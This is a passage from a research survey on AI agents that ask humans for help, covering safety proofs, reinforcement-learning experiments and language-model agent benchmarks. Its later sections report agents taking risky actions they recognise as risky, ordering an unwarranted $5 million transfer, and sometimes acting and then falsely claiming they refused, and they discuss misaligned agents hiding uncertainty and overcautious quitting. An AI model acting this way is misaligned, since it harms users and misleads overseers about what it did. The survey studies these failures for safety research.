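where C is a constant, the agent's own policy never causes E before one of the experts has done so. If E is a catastrophe and no expert would cause it, the agent will not cause it either.

The experts also demonstrate good strategies. At step t, the agent hands control to an expert at random with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that slowly gets longer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent does at least about as well as the best expert on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. The random hand-overs become rare only slowly. With γ = 0.99, around step one million, each lasts about 230 steps and the agent acts alone for about 100 steps in between, so an expert is in control about 70% of the time. This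 falls to about 4% around step 10¹².

The expected number of steps on which the value is too low has a fixed limit over the agent's whole life,

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. This limit rises in proportion to L, while L has to double for every extra bit in the description of the catastrophe. If K(E) + C is 50, L must be about 10¹⁵. With γ = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is then nearly 10¹⁹ steps. The real number may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful agent at this level of safety.

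The hand-over rule also makes the agent ask the expert to take over when an event is new but harmless. The agent may be unable to achieve anything that requires more skill than any expert has, because such an event would be new. Even reaching the millionth step counts as a new event with a short description, so with a large enough L the agent would hand over there even if nothing else had changed.

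No computer can run the agent as defined. Calculating the agent's value exactly would require determining how every possible program continues, including whether it ever stops, and no general procedure can do that. Cohen and Hutter describe a restricted prior that protects only against events a program can recognise quickly, but Ebtekar and Cohen think the resulting algorithm would still be very slow. They suggest that neural networks might approximate the agent, and leave experiments to future work.

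### What the expert and the agent each have to know

In all these proofs, the expert's task is easier than that of the people who trained the blocker. Saunders and colleagues needed overseers who could recognise every catastrophic action the agent proposed, whereas Ebtekar and Cohen require only an expert who knows a safe action. This difference matters, according to Cohen and Hutter, because people may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions as disastrous, even if they would never carry it out themselves. For instance, a pilot who follows the standard procedure avoids an obscure and dangerous combination of control settings without knowing about it, but might approve that combination if an agent proposed it.

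The expert still has to act safely in whatever state the agent has reached. Kosoy assumes this for every state, while Ebtekar and Cohen list it as an open question, because each expert inherits the consequences of others' earlier actions. Nobody can help if the agent asks only after entering a dead end. An agent might also build a successor without the hand-over rule, and an expert who takes over the original agent could then be unable to stop the successor.

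Each proof assumes that the agent has an ideal way to judge when to ask. Kosoy's agent has a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, the agents of Plaut and colleagues measure similarity perfectly, and the Golden Handcuffs agent uses a prior that no computer can evaluate. A learned substitute would make mistakes that the theorems don't allow for. For example, a novelty detector may judge a dangerous state to be familiar when sensor readings arrive late, and the agent would then act without asking.

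These agents ask about anything unfamiliar or unresolved, whether or not it is harmful, so they don't need to recognise danger. This is one reason they ask so often. A risk detector could reduce the number of questions by letting the agent proceed when a new situation looks safe, but the proofs would no longer cover those steps, and a missed danger could be fatal.

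## Experiments in which the agent hands over control

The agents in experiments use a learned score to decide when to ask, unlike those in the proofs. Researchers can count the requests and check whether they come in time.

### When asking is worth the cost

An agent should ask for help when

p × C > c,

where p is the probability that acting alone leads to a catastrophe, C is the cost of the catastrophe and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a catastrophe costs 10,000 and a request costs 1. The agent should then ask whenever p is above 0.01%. In a state where p is 0.5%, acting alone has an expected cost of 50, so the agent should clearly ask.

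The rule fails if the detector underestimates p. If it estimates 0.005% in that state, the expected cost appears to be only 0.5, and the agent acts alone. Over 200 such decisions, the agent saves 200 in requests but causes one catastrophe on average, at a cost of 10,000. Overestimates do less harm, because an unnecessary request never costs more than 1.

Probabilities this small are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.01%, someone would have to observe about 30,000 similar cases without a catastrophe.

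The rule also assumes that the expert always prevents the catastrophe. If it still happens with probability q after the expert takes over, asking pays off only when

(p − q) × C > c.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if the agent continues alone, and q the probability if it asks for help. With p = 0.5% and q = 0.4%, a request prevents an expected loss of 10, compared with 50 if q were 0. Mistakes by the expert raise q, and so does a late request. In a dead end, p and q are both 1, so asking achieves nothing. The CoinRun score of Kenton and colleagues had this problem because it worked best when the agent was already in mid-air.

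### Learning which states need a reset

A robot arm that has knocked a mug out of reach can't continue practising until someone puts the mug back. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call such a state irreversible because the agent cannot return to its starting states on its own. The state is not catastrophic, because a person can undo it. Their method, PAINT, lets the agent call for help, so nobody has to watch the whole of training.

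PAINT trains a classifier to estimate whether a state is reversible. A person provides the labels but has to judge only a few states per run. Between resets, every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the label changes at most once. The program finds this change by binary search. The person labels the middle state, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, about 17 answers are enough to label every state.

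The agent also learns to avoid irreversible states. Entering one earns a reward of R_min − ε, slightly below the lowest reward in the environment, and the agent continues to receive it at every later step. An action that leads there therefore has the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this value is −10, while staying among reversible states is worth at least 0. With correct labels, no reward can make it worthwhile to enter an irreversible state on purpose, although a small risk of getting stuck may still pay off.

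Xie and colleagues prove that if the classifier's estimate is never off by more than δ, the agent loses at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)². In the same example, an error of 1% allows a loss of 220, but the highest possible return is 100. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee unless the classifier is extremely accurate everywhere.

The agent requests a reset when the estimated probability that its state is reversible falls below 0.5. While it waits, it can take random actions to collect more varied examples of being stuck. A person then resets the scene and labels the new states in one sitting. In a maze task, the agent learned more slowly without the random actions.

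Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks. The maze has resets on a fixed schedule, so its agent does not request them.

| Task | Irreversible event | States a person had to label | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | Fixed schedule |
| Placing a mug | Dropping it outside a boundary | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
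| Running at a set speed | Flipping onto the back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Methods that need a label at every step used 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million in the running task. For the mug and the peg, PAINT needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods. One of these, Leave No Trace, requests a reset whenever the agent fails to get back to its starting position. Another learns without labels by estimating which of two states normally comes first. A method with no rule for requesting resets used only 10 but made little progress. In the running task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a version that was always given the true label.

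These savings depend on a person being able to undo the damage. PAINT's agent normally asks for help only after it is stuck, which would be too late if the irreversible event were a crash.

In the maze, the classifier correctly classified the route to the goal as reversible but everything else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because it leaves the agent less to explore. If the agent later had to reach a different goal, the same errors would be false alarms.

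Failing to detect an irreversible state can be more serious in this method, because a stuck agent that rates its state as reversible does not call for help. Xie and colleagues warn that this could happen when irreversible states first appear late in training. They also consider the need for thousands of labels a limitation, and had not yet tested PAINT on a real robot.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

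An agent can also fail without getting stuck or losing any of its skills, by pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2022) describes agents that do this in new conditions. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoids obstacles and enemies but often jumps over the coin on its way to the right-hand wall.

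*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether such an agent could ask for help in time. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for one step. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and every other outcome earned 0. The researchers ran each version on 1,000 levels and compared results at the same frequency of asking, so they did not have to choose a penalty for each request.

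The researchers first tried five signals based on the agent's choice of action. Depending on the signal, the agent handed over control when its most probable action had a low probability, when that action had a low raw score, when the action it had picked had a low probability, when the picked action had a low raw score, or when the entropy of its action probabilities (how evenly the probability is spread over the actions) was high. The researchers set the thresholds using the scores in the training levels.

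With each of the five signals, the agent did better than when it acted alone, even when it rarely asked for help, and no signal was clearly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin in the middle of the level, where it needed help. In training, the level ended at the wall, so standing there with the game still running was new to the agent.

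Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. It did best when given the agent's internal representation of the image. With raw images, it did only slightly better than the action-based signals, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

Asking the expert at random times worked about as well as using Deep SVDD and clearly better than using the action-based signals. Random requests occur throughout the level, so some come before the agent passes the coin. Since random requests did this well, the improvement over acting alone shows that the expert was useful, but not that the signals identified good moments to ask.

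To find out how much better an asking rule could be, the researchers trained two networks on the test levels to decide at each step who should act. Both did much better than random asking and even outperformed the expert acting alone. The first network received the raw image. It asked the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the original agent's internal representation. It asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was.

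This difference suggests that the original agent's network does not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn the full reward by running right, so it did not need to distinguish the coin from the background. If the network does not represent the coin, no signal based only on the agent's internal state could indicate that the coin had moved.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a newer version of the experiment, in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level. The average returns in its chart all lie between about 8 and 10, so even without help the agent collected the coin on roughly 80% of levels or more, presumably because the coin was often in its path. Help could improve the result only on the remaining levels.

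Two simple rules did best. Under the first, the agent asks for help when its most probable action has a low probability, and under the second, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than randomly deciding at the start of a level whether to hand it over.

Asking for help with a fixed probability per step works because the agent is more likely to ask on levels that take longer. With a probability of 1%, it has asked by step 50 on about 40% of levels and by step 300 on 95%, so an agent stuck at the wall usually gets help eventually. Plaut notes that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, most of these requests would come too late.

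Designers can avoid this mistake without an expert if they know what to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

### An expert the agent has never worked with

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for deciding when an agent should hand over control and when it should take it back. A trained agent, the novice, works with an expert on tasks that differ from those it was trained on. At each step, an asking policy decides which of them acts. This policy can use the current observation and the novice's internal signals, but it has no information about how the expert makes decisions. The researchers have no access to the expert or the test tasks while developing the policy.

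The benchmark subtracts αR̄ from the total reward for every step the expert takes, where R̄ is the average reward the expert earns per step and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. With α = 0.5, the deduction is 0.1 per expert step. If the novice and the expert together earn 10 points with 20 expert steps, the result is 8. If the expert plays all 50 steps, the result is 5. The benchmark repeats the test with several values of α and combines the results into one score.

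This score measures how efficiently the agent uses the expert and gives catastrophes no extra weight. In CoinRun, dying and running out of time both earn nothing, so an asking policy gains no more from preventing a death than from preventing a harmless timeout.

An asking policy usually has a threshold, which is difficult to set without the expert. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test on the training tasks. The novice has mastered these tasks, so it can stand in for the expert. Another agent, trained on only a few of the tasks, takes the novice's place. The researchers then choose the threshold that works best for this pair.

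The weaker agent has to perform about as poorly on the training tasks as the novice will on the test tasks, so the procedure requires a figure for the novice's test performance. Danesh and colleagues accepted rough matches and excluded environments where they could not find one. The procedure worked poorly in many of the excluded environments, so the published results probably overstate its reliability.

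The final comparison covered 19 environments: three gridworlds, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The researchers tested more than 2,600 asking policies from 23 methods. In 14 of the environments, methods tuned by the simulated test did better than fixed rules such as always asking. But no method had the best score in more than three environments. Asking at random with a tuned probability beat more complicated methods in several environments. Signals based on the novice's action scores did better than Deep SVDD in 10.

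Most methods also scored far below the best known policies, which were neural networks trained on the test tasks with the expert present. To find out why, Danesh and colleagues first replaced the simulated test with a perfect one, and the results hardly changed in most environments. They then replaced the asking rules with those neural networks, and the results improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule.

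That conclusion is plausible, but the networks had also trained with the real expert on the real test tasks, which gave them information the simpler rules lacked. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from the more flexible rule. In 15 environments, the networks did better with the raw observation than with only the novice's internal signals. This fits the CoinRun result, in which the agent's internal state apparently contained no trace of the coin.

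The benchmark's experts are programs that always answer immediately, and the cost of asking them is fixed. Danesh and colleagues point out that real experts vary and have biases, and that the cost of asking them can change over time.

### A language model as the helper

A helper that costs less than a person may also give worse advice. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested language models of seven sizes as helpers for an agent on a version of FrozenLake without slippery ice. When the agent is uncertain, the program gives the model a description of the agent's position, goal, nearby cells and intended move. The model then picks one of the four directions.

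To measure uncertainty, the program runs the agent's network 100 times on the same state, randomly switching off a fifth of its units each time. It adds a measure of how much the runs disagree to a measure of how undecided each run is on average. The sum is equal to the entropy of the averaged action probabilities,

H = −Σ p̄(a) log p̄(a),

where p̄(a) is the average probability of action a. It is 0 when the agent is certain and about 1.39 when all four moves are equally likely. The rule therefore responds to the agent's indecision, whatever the cause, and does not estimate danger.

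On new maps of the same size as in training, help made almost no difference, and some models made the agent perform worse. On the eight-by-eight maps, the agent reached the goal 79% of the time alone but only 71% of the time with a model of 3 billion parameters, even though it asked for help on only 15% of steps. Monteiro and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each model, and models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed high thresholds to prevent bad advice.

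The gains came when an agent trained on eight-by-eight maps had to cross smaller ones. The table shows its results on four-by-four maps.

| Helper's size (parameters) | Episodes that reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0% | 47.0 |
| 0.5 billion | 0% | 41.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 37% | 6.9 |
| 3 billion | 0% | 44.6 |
| 7 billion | 0% | 61.0 |
| 14 billion | 7% | 56.6 |
| 32 billion | 95% | 7.7 |
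| 72 billion | 95% | 8.0 |

The two largest models clearly helped, but this does not show that the agent had learned when to ask, because it asked at every step on all the smaller maps. Monteiro and colleagues argue that the success came from combining the agent with the model, since language models alone did badly. But they made this comparison only on the same-size maps.

The models also differ in safety, which the success rates do not show. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 63% of episodes failed, and the episodes were so short that at least half of them must have ended in a hole. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the agent never reached the goal, but every episode lasted exactly 61 steps, which suggests that it wandered until time ran out. If falling into a hole is a catastrophe, the smaller model is by far the more dangerous helper, despite its higher success rate. Its input identified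 which neighbouring cells were holes, so it had the information to avoid them.

A helper can also fail because it has too little information. *ASK in the Dark* (2026), a follow-up, tested the original method on an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, and the method did poorly. It did better when the language model also received the places visited, the previous actions and a map of the explored area, and reasoned in steps. The agent's uncertainty was still a useful signal for when to ask, so the problem was the question it sent to the helper.

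### Confident errors in familiar-looking states

Plaut argues that an agent should treat unfamiliar situations with caution because its training may not determine the right action. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training data indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Designers could add vases to the training, but not every object the robot might meet. Constant supervision would need too many people, and they might react too slowly. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise such situations themselves and ask for help. The regret guarantees that Plaut and colleagues proved are a formal version of this idea.

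The argument is strong for cases like the vase, but it helps only if the agent can detect what is new. In CoinRun, the agent ran past the moved coin without asking for help, apparently because the level looked normal to it, although a person would have noticed the change at once. Plaut suggests that moving a small object is a subtler change than novelty detectors normally have to find. Lowering the threshold would make the agent ask more often, but not necessarily near the coin.

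Some dangerous states, such as the edge of the lava, are entirely familiar to the agent, and a rare failure may have occurred unnoticed in training. Plaut's argument explicitly excludes failures that already occurred in training. In both cases, an agent needs a detector that has learned to recognize danger.

Close calls, such as a car missing another by a few centimetres, are one possible source of such knowledge. Nobody gets hurt, yet it is clear afterwards that the situation was dangerous. Plaut lists learning from close calls as an open problem. They are difficult to handle because the proofs assume that similar situations carry similar risks, and a near miss is almost the same situation as a crash.

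An agent that recognises danger may still not get help in time. The four-legged robot's safety critic gave about 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground, but the Pong overseers, who were already watching, needed 0.8 seconds to judge one image. Plaut therefore proposes that the agent act cautiously until help arrives, by doing nothing or by following a fallback policy. For a robot that is losing its balance, the fallback has to be a skill it already has.

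The number of experts also limits this approach. If 100 agents each need a person 1% of the time, one person is busy all day and requests start to queue. A change that affects all the agents, such as a snowstorm, could make them all ask for help at once. Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor, but argues that nobody should use agents for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision.

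Plaut also concedes that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its designers', would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. The proposal is to train agents to be uncertain about their objective, which would give them a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch agents that are already misaligned.

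## Language-model agents in test environments

A language model can advise an agent or act as the agent itself. As the agent, it reads a user's instruction, chooses an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and chooses the next action. The state consists of text: the instruction, the documents the agent has opened, the outputs of its tools and its own plan.

A gridworld agent starts without information that lava is harmful, but a language model was trained on text about deleted databases and mistaken payments. It already has general knowledge of danger but may not apply it when it acts. Context also matters more for a language-model agent. Deleting a file is harmless if it is a temporary copy but may be a catastrophe if it is the only record of something, and the agent may have to open other documents to find out which it is.

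### From knowing a risk to avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested agents' knowledge of risks separately from their actions. They used ToolEmu, a test environment with 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the outputs of tools such as bank accounts and file systems. They collected 934 runs by several agents. A language model picked out 524 runs with a risky action, and 328 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and checked the rest by hand.

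Each of these runs supplied three tests. In the knowledge test, the model reads a short summary and judges whether what the agent did was risky. One such summary might describe an agent that found a user's disk nearly full and deleted files without checking whether they were important. In the identification test, the model makes the same judgment from the full record of the run. In the execution test, the researchers cut the record just before the risky action and let the model continue as the agent. Another language model rates the safety of the tested model's actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passes.

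| Test | Range over nine models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Above 98% | Above 98% |
| Identification | 60.3% to 88.4% | 78.2% |
| Execution | 4.8% to 25.6% | 13.3% |

The models recognised nearly every risk in a summary and most of them in a full record, but rarely avoided the same risks when acting. This gap was no smaller for models that people rated as more capable. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a similar gap.

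The drop is real, but two features of the tests exaggerate it. The first two tests contain only risky cases, so a model that answered "yes" every time would pass both without recognising any risk. The execution test starts from situations in which an agent had previously taken a risky action. The evaluator found a risky action in 56% of the 934 original runs, so agents avoided risk far more often in the full set of tasks than the 13.3% suggests.

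### A second model as a blocker

Since the models recognised risks better than they avoided them, Tang and colleagues used the same model a second time as a verifier, which checks each proposed action. If the action looks risky, the verifier criticises it and the agent proposes another, until an action passes or the attempts run out. Before the verifier runs, an abstractor summarises the record, because the models had done best with summaries.

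The verifier is a blocker in the HIRL sense, but it needs no training on labelled examples of danger. It also doesn't need to rank substitute actions, because the agent proposes the next one itself.

| Model | Pass rate with no safety instructions | With a safety prompt | With verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
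| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| Average of all eight models | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

The average pass rate rose by 55.3 percentage points, which Tang and colleagues describe as a 55.3% reduction in risky actions. The number of failures fell by about 64%. The safety prompt, which only tells the agent to watch for risks, also produced more than half of the improvement.

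About 31% of the tests still ended in failure. The verifier and the agent are the same model, so both will miss any danger the model can't detect. The pass rates also measure only safety, so they don't show how many harmless actions the verifier rejected.

### Giving the agent permission to quit

An even simpler measure is to tell the agent that it may stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models on the same 144 ToolEmu tasks with three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A researcher unfamiliar with ToolEmu wrote the third prompt, so it was not tailored to the test.

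In one task, the user asks the agent to give a delivery person called Alice Smith access to a smart lock, but it is unclear which person the user means. The agent stops and asks when it has the option to quit, and goes ahead when it doesn't.

A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Just mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17 on average, while the explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. The explicit instructions also lowered helpfulness by 0.03, a drop that Bonagiri and colleagues consider negligible.

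That average includes several models that rarely quit. The table shows the five that quit more than a quarter of the tasks, along with GPT-5 and Llama 3.3.

| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | +0.67 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | +0.36 | −0.12 |
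| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | +0.12 | +0.15 |

For the first five models, on average, safety rose by 0.73 and helpfulness fell by 0.15. This is still a good trade, but the loss in helpfulness is five times the overall figure.

Quitting is likely to have a greater downside in ordinary use. Every ToolEmu task contains a hidden risk, and in these runs the environment also adjusted its responses to make failure more likely. An agent that quits 72% of such tasks may often be right to do so. The test does not measure how often the same agent would quit a harmless task, which would be a false alarm.

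### Tasks that an agent should decline

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of error using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. In the first, the agent should do what the user asks, while in the second, the changed detail is a reason to refuse or ask a question. The agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random scores at most 25%.

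Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. The models correctly handled an average of 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline.

Of the eight categories, the closest to the question of catastrophes is high-stakes requests, where acting could have consequences out of proportion to the task. The benchmark also reports the share of these requests that a model declined, counting only pairs in which it handled the ordinary task correctly. The last column of the table gives the share of ordinary tasks handled correctly, which is the first score divided by the second.

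| Model | High-stakes pairs right | Declined when it should, given that it handled the ordinary task | Ordinary tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 60.1% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.1% | 77.5% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 45.0% | 74.4% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.3% | 51.0% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 10.0% | 67% |
| Average of all 17 models | 36.4% | 52.2% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 handled more of the ordinary tasks than GPT-5 but declined fewer of the dangerous ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, although it did not clearly decline about 40% of the high-stakes requests. Opus 4.7 would be the better choice for preventing catastrophes, despite its lower score. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a difference of three points corresponds to about one pair.

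The models were hardly more likely to refuse a task they should have declined when it involved changing something (63%) than when it asked only for information (62%). Three models ordered a bank transfer of $5 million that they should have declined, and it failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of all the tasks that the agent should have declined, it carried out the action and then claimed that it had refused. Where the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after that reason had already appeared in a tool's output, so the agent had the information but did not act on it, as in the execution test.

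Some failures in *AgentAbstain* were harmless, however. In 17.8% of the tasks that the agent should have declined, it did not take the critical action but did not clearly refuse or ask the user either. The benchmark counts this as an error because the user does not learn what went wrong. It would be a success for a blocker that only has to prevent harm.

### Asking too much and guessing

Declining a task protects the user but leaves the work unfinished, and in many cases the agent could finish it after asking one good question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask such questions in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed important information or made it confusing, creating three to five obstacles per task and 1,131 in all. For example, a database question may ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

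An agent can call a tool that stands in for a person. If its question is about one of the obstacles, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The benchmark combines two measures: precision, the share of questions that were relevant, and recall, the share of obstacles resolved. Its score, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five obstacles has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its score is 14.5%.

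The following table gives the results for the database tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Obstacles resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
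| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The GPT models mostly guessed. Gemini found more of the obstacles but asked many vague questions. In the programming tasks, no model resolved more than 36.2% of the obstacles or solved more than 9.4% of the tasks.

These success rates are low partly because an agent fails the whole task if it misses a single obstacle. If an agent had a 61% chance of resolving each obstacle, independently of the others, it would resolve all the obstacles in a four-obstacle task in about 14% of attempts. It would succeed at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

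The agents could not see most of the obstacles until they started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 received only the task description, without access to the database, the share of obstacles it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent required to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the obstacles.

Ask-F1 suits tasks where a wrong guess wastes time, but it is a poor measure where one could be catastrophic. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves all five obstacles scores 18%, while one that asks two good questions and leaves three obstacles unresolved scores 57%. If any of those three could lead to a catastrophe, the first agent is much safer. Under the rule p × C > c, a very harmful catastrophe (a large C) justifies many unnecessary questions.

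Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model, with a reward based on Ask-F1. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training in one of the two domains also helped in the other. This transfer is some evidence that a model can learn a general skill of knowing when to ask, although both domains involve writing code against a specification.

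### Training a phone agent to ask

Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *InquireMobile*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to operate a phone and consult the user before risky steps. They collected about 80,000 screenshots by wandering through apps. Annotators picked out 975 that showed situations in which an agent should ask the user, such as payments, logins and file deletions. The researchers added 3,000 examples of ordinary use so that the model would also learn to operate the phone.

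The model first learned to imitate these examples. It then practised with a reward that added three parts: 1 for correctly formatted output and −1 otherwise, 1 for the right type of action, and up to 1 for the action's details. One type of action was to call the user, and the details were then scored by how much the wording of the model's question overlapped with a reference question. If the model asks at the right moment and its question overlaps halfway with the reference, it earns 2.5. If it presses the payment button instead, it earns 1 for the format and nothing for the type of action.

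This reward treats both kinds of mistake the same. A model that asks when it should simply tap also gets no reward for the action type. Unlike a blocker with a deliberately low threshold, the model is not trained to avoid misses more than false alarms.

On 190 test instructions, half in Chinese and half in English, the trained model asked correctly at the right moment in 52.6% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the best model without this training. But the trained model completed only 7.9% of the tasks, because it often failed to operate the apps. The best of the other models completed 6.3%.

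Ai and colleagues designed every test instruction to require the user's help, so the 52.6% does not measure how often the agent would interrupt unnecessarily. The instructions also involve the same kinds of situation as the training data, such as payments and permissions, so the test provides little evidence of how the agent would handle kinds of danger that the annotators had not thought of.

### Turning warnings into written rules

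The 975 labelled screenshots give the model examples of when to ask. A much less informative signal may be enough for a model that already has broad knowledge of the world. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) introduced EPO-Safe, which tells an agent only that a step was dangerous, not why.

The agent plans a whole sequence of actions, and the program carries it out and marks the dangerous steps. After a few attempts, the agent reviews them and writes up to ten rules, which become part of its instructions for the next round. The model's weights do not change, so the agent keeps only these rules.

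In one gridworld, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. Pushing the box straight down takes five steps and earns 45, but leaves the box stuck in a corner. A score hidden from the agent deducts 10 for this. A longer route takes seven steps and earns 43 on both scores. After one round of warnings, the agent wrote that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering it from the west was safe.

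Gallego tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in five gridworlds. Safe behaviour usually appeared within one or two rounds, which the paper puts at 5 to 15 episodes. The typical final round had no warnings, but this does not always mean that the agent was safe. In a gridworld where a supervisor is sometimes absent, Claude's typical final round had no warnings but a hidden score of 25, compared with 41 for the safe route.

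The rules are easy to check and correct, a clear advantage over a neural network's danger score. When the program wrongly marked half of all harmless steps as dangerous, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average, though by 59% in the gridworld with the supervisor. Missed warnings are probably worse, as Gallego expects, because without a warning the agent has no reason to write a rule.

The paper also argues that agents become less safe when they reflect on reward alone. In a boat race, such an agent switched from the right direction to the wrong one within two rounds. Two problems weaken this evidence. The program told the agent "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when it had done something dangerous, so the agent received false reassurance as well as reward. The wrong direction also earned a lower visible reward than the right one (−5 compared with 10), so the agent was not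 trading safety for reward.

EPO-Safe worked about as well in five simple text scenarios, including a database migration and a software release. The agent learned new rules in each scenario, so the experiments don't show whether rules from one setting protect the agent in another. Like the agents that learned from their own crashes, this agent can learn a rule only after doing something dangerous.

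### Predicting where a plan is heading

Some dangerous plans consist of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent might find an internal file, copy it to a shared folder and then create a public link to the folder. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a detector for such sequences. Like the robot filters, it uses a world model to predict latent states. A language model first turns the text into numbers, and a small network keeps a running summary of everything that has happened. Before each action, the detector predicts the next state and computes two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up.

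The second score needs labels for the steps that lead up to the harm. If the first dangerous action is d steps away, the training target is

exp(−(d − 1)/ρ),

where ρ sets how fast the target falls with distance. Beyond a fixed number of steps, it is zero. With ρ = 2, copying the file gets a target of 1 because the dangerous action comes next, and finding it gets 0.61. ReAP's target depended on how far a failed run had progressed, but this one depends on when the danger came.

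The detector blocks an action if the immediate danger exceeds one threshold, holds it if the combined evidence exceeds a second, and otherwise lets it pass. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe runs, to limit the share of those runs with a false alarm. They trained the detector and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, then tested it unchanged on three others.

| Benchmark | Dangerous runs caught | Safe runs with a false alarm |
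|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (runs not used in training) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

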